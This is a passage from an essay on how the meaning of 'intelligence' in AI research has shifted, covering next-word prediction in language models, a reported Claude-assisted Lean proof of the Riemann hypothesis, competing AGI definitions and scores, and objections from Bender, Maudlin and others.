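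Norvig's case is strong if the goal is a good transcript, but weaker as an answer to Chomsky's main interest, which is how human beings come to have language. A model trained on far more language than any child hears could predict every sentence people say, and we still wouldn't know how children acquire language. Better predictions alone won't settle the argument, because the two men disagree partly about which question to ask.

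Dick connects this dispute to fairness, since people harmed by a prediction also want to know why it was made. MYCIN could display the rule behind a conclusion, and Feigenbaum thought doctors would never have accepted it otherwise. A trained network has no such rule to display. A readable rule can still be unfair, but it is easier to challenge. Dick also cites a 2016 investigation in which Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica found that risk scores used in American courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The company that sold the scores did not publish its calculations, so defendants lacked an explanation for commercial reasons, not because a network was too complicated to interpret.

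### Whose word is "intelligence"?

With expert systems, researchers revised their theory of intelligence because of how their machines had performed. Machine performance also drove the turn to data, but that turn changed researchers' methods, and which of two old approaches dominated, more clearly than it changed their theory of intelligence. Tesauro's program would count as somewhat intelligent by Newell and Simon's measure, though only at backgammon, because it achieves a stated end in difficult and varied circumstances.

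By Dick's account, companies and public institutions apply the name "artificial intelligence" to machine learning more readily than many of its theorists do. In "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", published in the same issue of the journal, the leading machine learning researcher Michael Jordan separates "human-imitative AI" from two other aims. One is to augment human abilities, as a search engine does for memory. The other is to build infrastructure, such as transport or medical systems, that uses data to work well and safely. He argues that imitating people is neither necessary nor sufficient for these aims, and that it gets too much attention in public discussion. Human imitation could still dominate that discussion, as Jordan finds, even if researchers have largely stopped using humans as their model, as Dick finds.

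The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in an encyclopedia article also called *Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that companies corrupted a purer use of the term. She says it was a marketing term from the beginning, which McCarthy and his colleagues needed to group unrelated problems together for a funder and to set themselves apart from cybernetics, the rival study of control and communication in animals and machines. She adds that when AI was out of fashion, researchers often kept working on the same problems without using the name.

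However, a company can sell a prediction system as AI without believing that intelligence is prediction. The label attracts customers largely because they still associate it with something like a human mind, so this marketing works best if the public has kept the old meaning.

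## Language models and the claim that machines have minds

In 2019 Dick wrote, correctly, that machine learning systems showed "a rather limited range of intelligent behavior". A program might translate, label photographs or play a board game, but it usually did only one of these. Large language models have made that description obsolete. One model can hold a conversation, write software and help prove theorems, and some researchers now argue that such models have general intelligence. Yet developers still begin by training them on prediction, the task that Dick thought so limited.

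### From the next word to a theorem

Like IBM's speech recognition system of the 1970s, a language model estimates how probable a piece of text is. For the words w₁ to wₙ, the model breaks the estimate into steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. (Models work with tokens, which can be parts of words.) In training, software runs the model on passages that people wrote and adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next word more probable. The usual penalty for each word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If p is 1/4, the penalty is 2, and raising p to 1/2 cuts the penalty to 1.

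*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) describes how a trained language model writes. The model turns the text so far into probabilities for the next word, the software picks a word and adds it to the end, and the same model runs again on the longer text. After "The cat sat on the", the model gives "mat" and "chair" high probabilities and "coffee" almost none, although nobody programmed a rule about what cats sit on.

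Continuing text is a broad skill, because people have written exam answers, working programs and mathematical proofs, and a model has to learn to continue all of them. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment by Brown and colleagues, who found that a model with 175 billion weights could pick up a task from a few examples. For example, if the text lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the most likely continuation is the fourth word's translation.

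A model with only this training continues a text, which isn't always what a user wants. In a list of questions, for instance, a question is most likely to be followed by another question. Companies therefore train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. They have also trained models to write out their working before they answer. To multiply 34 by 27, a model can write 34 × 20 = 680, then 34 × 7 = 238, then 680 + 238 = 918. Each line becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. Choi points out that this changes only the training, not the machinery.

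Programming and mathematics suit such training because software can check the answers. Developers can reward answers that work, whether or not a person would have written them, much as TD-Gammon learned from wins and losses. The word "prediction" still describes how the model produces text, but it no longer describes everything developers train it to do.

The most striking result so far concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof working with the company's model, Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than as an ordinary paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities'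 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, and two of them have themselves been proved unable to accept a false one. Human experts still had to vet the formal statement beforehand, because a checker can't determine whether it means what mathematicians think it means.

An explanation that people can follow is taking longer. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems. As of 22 November, it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Dick had complained about models that predict that something is so without explaining why. A proof is different because it consists of reasons, and anyone can inspect any line. But for now, mathematicians know that the Generalized Riemann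 Hypothesis is true without having a complete account of the proof that a person could follow.

Six months earlier, Dick was due to lecture on nearly the same subject. The Fields Institute announced her May 2026 talk, "Mathematical Universalism and its Discontents", as a history of the repeatedly failed dream that computers might verify all mathematical knowledge. She was also to ask whose authority grows or shrinks when machines decide what is true. One verified theorem makes that question more pressing, though it doesn't fulfil the dream.

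### Has the human exemplar come back?

Dick's claim that the human exemplar has "largely been displaced" is still right about design, since engineers did not build language models by working out how people think. The linguist Leon Bergen, quoted by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, says that the models learned about the world "through processes unlike human learning". Choi compares how a model picks out relevant earlier words to how people group information in memory, but he does not say that the design came from human memory.

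Language models depend far more on data from people than the self-taught backgammon program did. Bender describes models built from text that companies took from the internet and from libraries of pirated books, then refined using judgements by poorly paid workers. She cites an estimate that about 80% of the effort in making a machine learning product goes into data work. Olivia Guest (2026), in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, goes further and argues that all AI involves human cognition, because it consists of artefacts that appear to do people's cognitive work. Dick's claim is compatible with this because it was about what researchers try to copy. A model trained on human writing copies what people wrote, not necessarily how they thought. A published proof, for example, usually leaves out the author's failed attempts.

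In *An introduction to the history of AI*, published in 2023, Dick and her co-authors call the output of tools such as ChatGPT "pastiche" that often reflects stereotypes. The word suits an essay or picture in a familiar style, but it fits the Riemann proof poorly, because the proof draws on published results but had no earlier proof to imitate. Dick and her co-authors also emphasize continuity more than Dick did in 2019. They argue that symbolic AI, expert systems and machine learning share managerial, military and industrial ways of thinking despite their technical differences.

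As a yardstick, the human being is plainly back. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its cognitive skills. They take their list of skills from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different mental tests go together. They then adapt human tests for machines, score ten broad abilities out of 10, and add up the results:

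| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (100 = AGI)** | **27** | **57** |

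These scores date from October 2025, and developers have released stronger models since. The zeros for storing memories come from tests such as asking a model about a conversation from the day before. The total depends heavily on weighting all ten abilities equally, so a model could score 90 without being able to form any lasting memory. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, which covers topics up to calculus, so a model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis could not score higher there. Hendrycks and colleagues set this limit because they wanted to measure breadth rather than superhuman skill.

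The choice of which humans set the standard also matters. In her 2025 interview with Simon Fraser University, Dick said that AI and the hype around it reinforce "very narrow visions of what constitutes intelligence". She found it remarkable how quickly people credited computers with intelligence in the 1940s and 1950s, after Europeans had for centuries denied it to the people they enslaved and colonised. Some sample questions in *A Definition of AGI* assume a particular education, such as those about the Congress of Vienna and the poses of Greek and Roman statues. But history and culture together count for only 4 points out of 100, and this criticism is much weaker for the tests of memory or speed.

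*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that whether a machine counts as "human-level" depends on which test it takes and which people it is compared with, who are often a small sample or one chosen for convenience. As a remedy, it proposes rating each level of an ability by the share of the whole population who would succeed at a task of that difficulty.

### Has general intelligence already arrived?

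In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they use a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Johnson explains that they look for breadth across subjects and real competence within them. They don't require perfection, mastery of everything or a human way of thinking, since no person is perfect and the human brain is only one possible design.

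They then consider increasingly demanding evidence. At the first level, a machine can converse adequately. In a Turing test, judges exchange text with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. In a 2025 test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. At the second level, a machine performs like an expert, for example by winning a gold medal in an olympiad. The third level requires revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. The four authors hold that the best models have passed the first two levels, and that this is more evidence than we demand of one another, since we credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do alone.

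Most of their replies to objections take this form. They answer the objection that models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories. When the objection is that models lack bodies, they cite Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They accept that models need far more examples than a child does, but reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. They also accept that models don't set their own goals, but say the same would be true of an oracle that answered every question correctly.

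Some of these replies are too quick. Hawking, for example, had a body and had grown up using it. The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noticed that the four authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it "an anthropocentric bias" to include what humans do with their bodies. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that they switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same.

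Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, argues against inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. A gigantic table listing a sensible reply to every possible conversation would behave intelligently, but nobody would call it intelligent. When we judge other people by their behaviour, we also know that they have human brains, so we have good reason to think they produce their answers roughly as we do. We know that language models came about very differently, and Maudlin argues that taking this into account is sound reasoning, not prejudice. He is right that it is relevant evidence, but it is harder to say whether it should outweigh a very wide range of successful behaviour, because nobody knows in detail how brains produce such behaviour.

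Dick raised a different doubt in the 2025 interview, saying that generative AI gets things wrong largely because it has "no access to the world", only to the partial data that people give it. The four authors answer a similar objection by saying that a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A language model can meet that test by predicting that a glass bottle will break on concrete, without ever having seen one fall. Dick's point has more force where nobody has recorded the facts than where a system can run its own program and read the error message.

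The four authors and Hendrycks and colleagues both measure machines against people, but they reach opposite verdicts, largely because they use different standards. Hendrycks and colleagues require the whole profile of a well-educated adult, and GPT-5's zero for storing memories was enough to rule it out. The four authors ask for the kind of flexible competence found in individual people, who can have large gaps in their abilities. Someone with severe amnesia may be unable to form new memories, but we don't usually conclude that they lack general intelligence.

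In this case the machines' performance clearly came before the arguments over definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as machines master tasks that once seemed to require human intellect. This shift is the AI effect, and they want a fixed standard. The four authors instead drop requirements, such as a body or goals of one's own, that current machines don't meet. Both groups are researchers debating a technical term, so this is weak evidence that the public now means something different by "intelligent".

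### Bender's objection

Emily Bender rejects the terms of this debate. She argues that "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies. Companies apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, choose chess moves, match photographs of faces and generate text. These are mostly separate systems, but selling them under one name suggests that a single flexible learner does everything. That is a good reason to distrust sentences beginning "AI can now", but it has less force against a claim about a particular language model, because a single model can now converse, program and do mathematics.

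Bender also warns about the ELIZA effect. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot that followed simple rules, such as answering "You hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?" He expected anyone who saw the rules to realise it understood nothing. But his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Bender argues that we understand language by working out what its author must have meant, so we automatically imagine a mind behind the words, even when a machine produced them.

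The ELIZA effect makes the feeling of talking to someone poor evidence of a mind, but it doesn't show that there is no mind, since we would imagine one in either case. The effect also can't explain away the Riemann proof, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on anyone's impressions.

### Winning by definition

Choi tries to settle whether machines are intelligent by defining intelligence mathematically. His measure, intelligence density, is

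I = log₂ N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce and C is the length of its full description in bits. A table of the 100 products of single digits, at 7 bits each, has C = 700 and scores log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. Bigger tables score lower, because C grows much faster than log₂ N. The ordinary method of long multiplication takes about 800 bits to describe, however long the numbers are. For numbers with n digits, N is about 10²ⁿ, so I is about 6.6n/800, which is 0.08 for ten digits and 8 for a thousand.

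Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if the quantity I grows without limit as the subject gets larger. Maudlin's table of conversations fails this test, as Maudlin would want. Even a table of 100-word conversations would need about 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Language models, human brains and long multiplication all pass.

Choi anticipates the objection that he has changed the meaning of "intelligence" instead of showing that machines have any. He replies that this "redefinition objection" assumes there is a real intelligence that his definition misses, although nobody has agreed on what that is. He says that if intelligence is a natural kind, his formula measures it, and if not, the formula still measures something real and useful.

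The second half of that reply is reasonable, but the first half needs an argument he doesn't give. His definition isn't right just because people disagree about which one is. A measure that puts long multiplication in the same class as a human brain is far from what most people want to know when they ask whether a machine is intelligent.

Redefining a word can still be worthwhile. Joseph Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) borrows an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. "Fish" once meant roughly any animal that lives in the sea, including whales. Zoologists narrowed the concept to exclude whales because the narrower one was more useful to science. But a zoologist who says that whales aren't fish doesn't contradict a sailor who calls them fish in the old sense.

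The same caution applies to "intelligent". Dick's history shows that people have meant such different things by the word that we can't conclude anything about a machine's mind from the claim that it is intelligent until the speaker says which standard it meets. But the history can't show that machines lack minds, just as people had to examine whales, not the changing meaning of "fish", to find out whether whales have gills.

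Whether a machine has experiences is a further question. Choi deliberately leaves consciousness out of his definition and, citing the neuroscientist Anil Seth, says people persistently confuse it with intelligence. Either could exist without the other, since an animal can presumably feel pain without being able to do arithmetic, and a program might prove theorems without feeling anything.

Researchers can examine a machine for evidence of thought and understanding, at least. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence. Researchers can test what a model does, look for information encoded in its internal activity, or alter that activity to see whether the model uses the information. Altering the activity gives the strongest evidence and would partly meet Maudlin's demand to know how a machine produces its answers. So far, nearly all the evidence about language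 models that act as agents comes from testing their behaviour.
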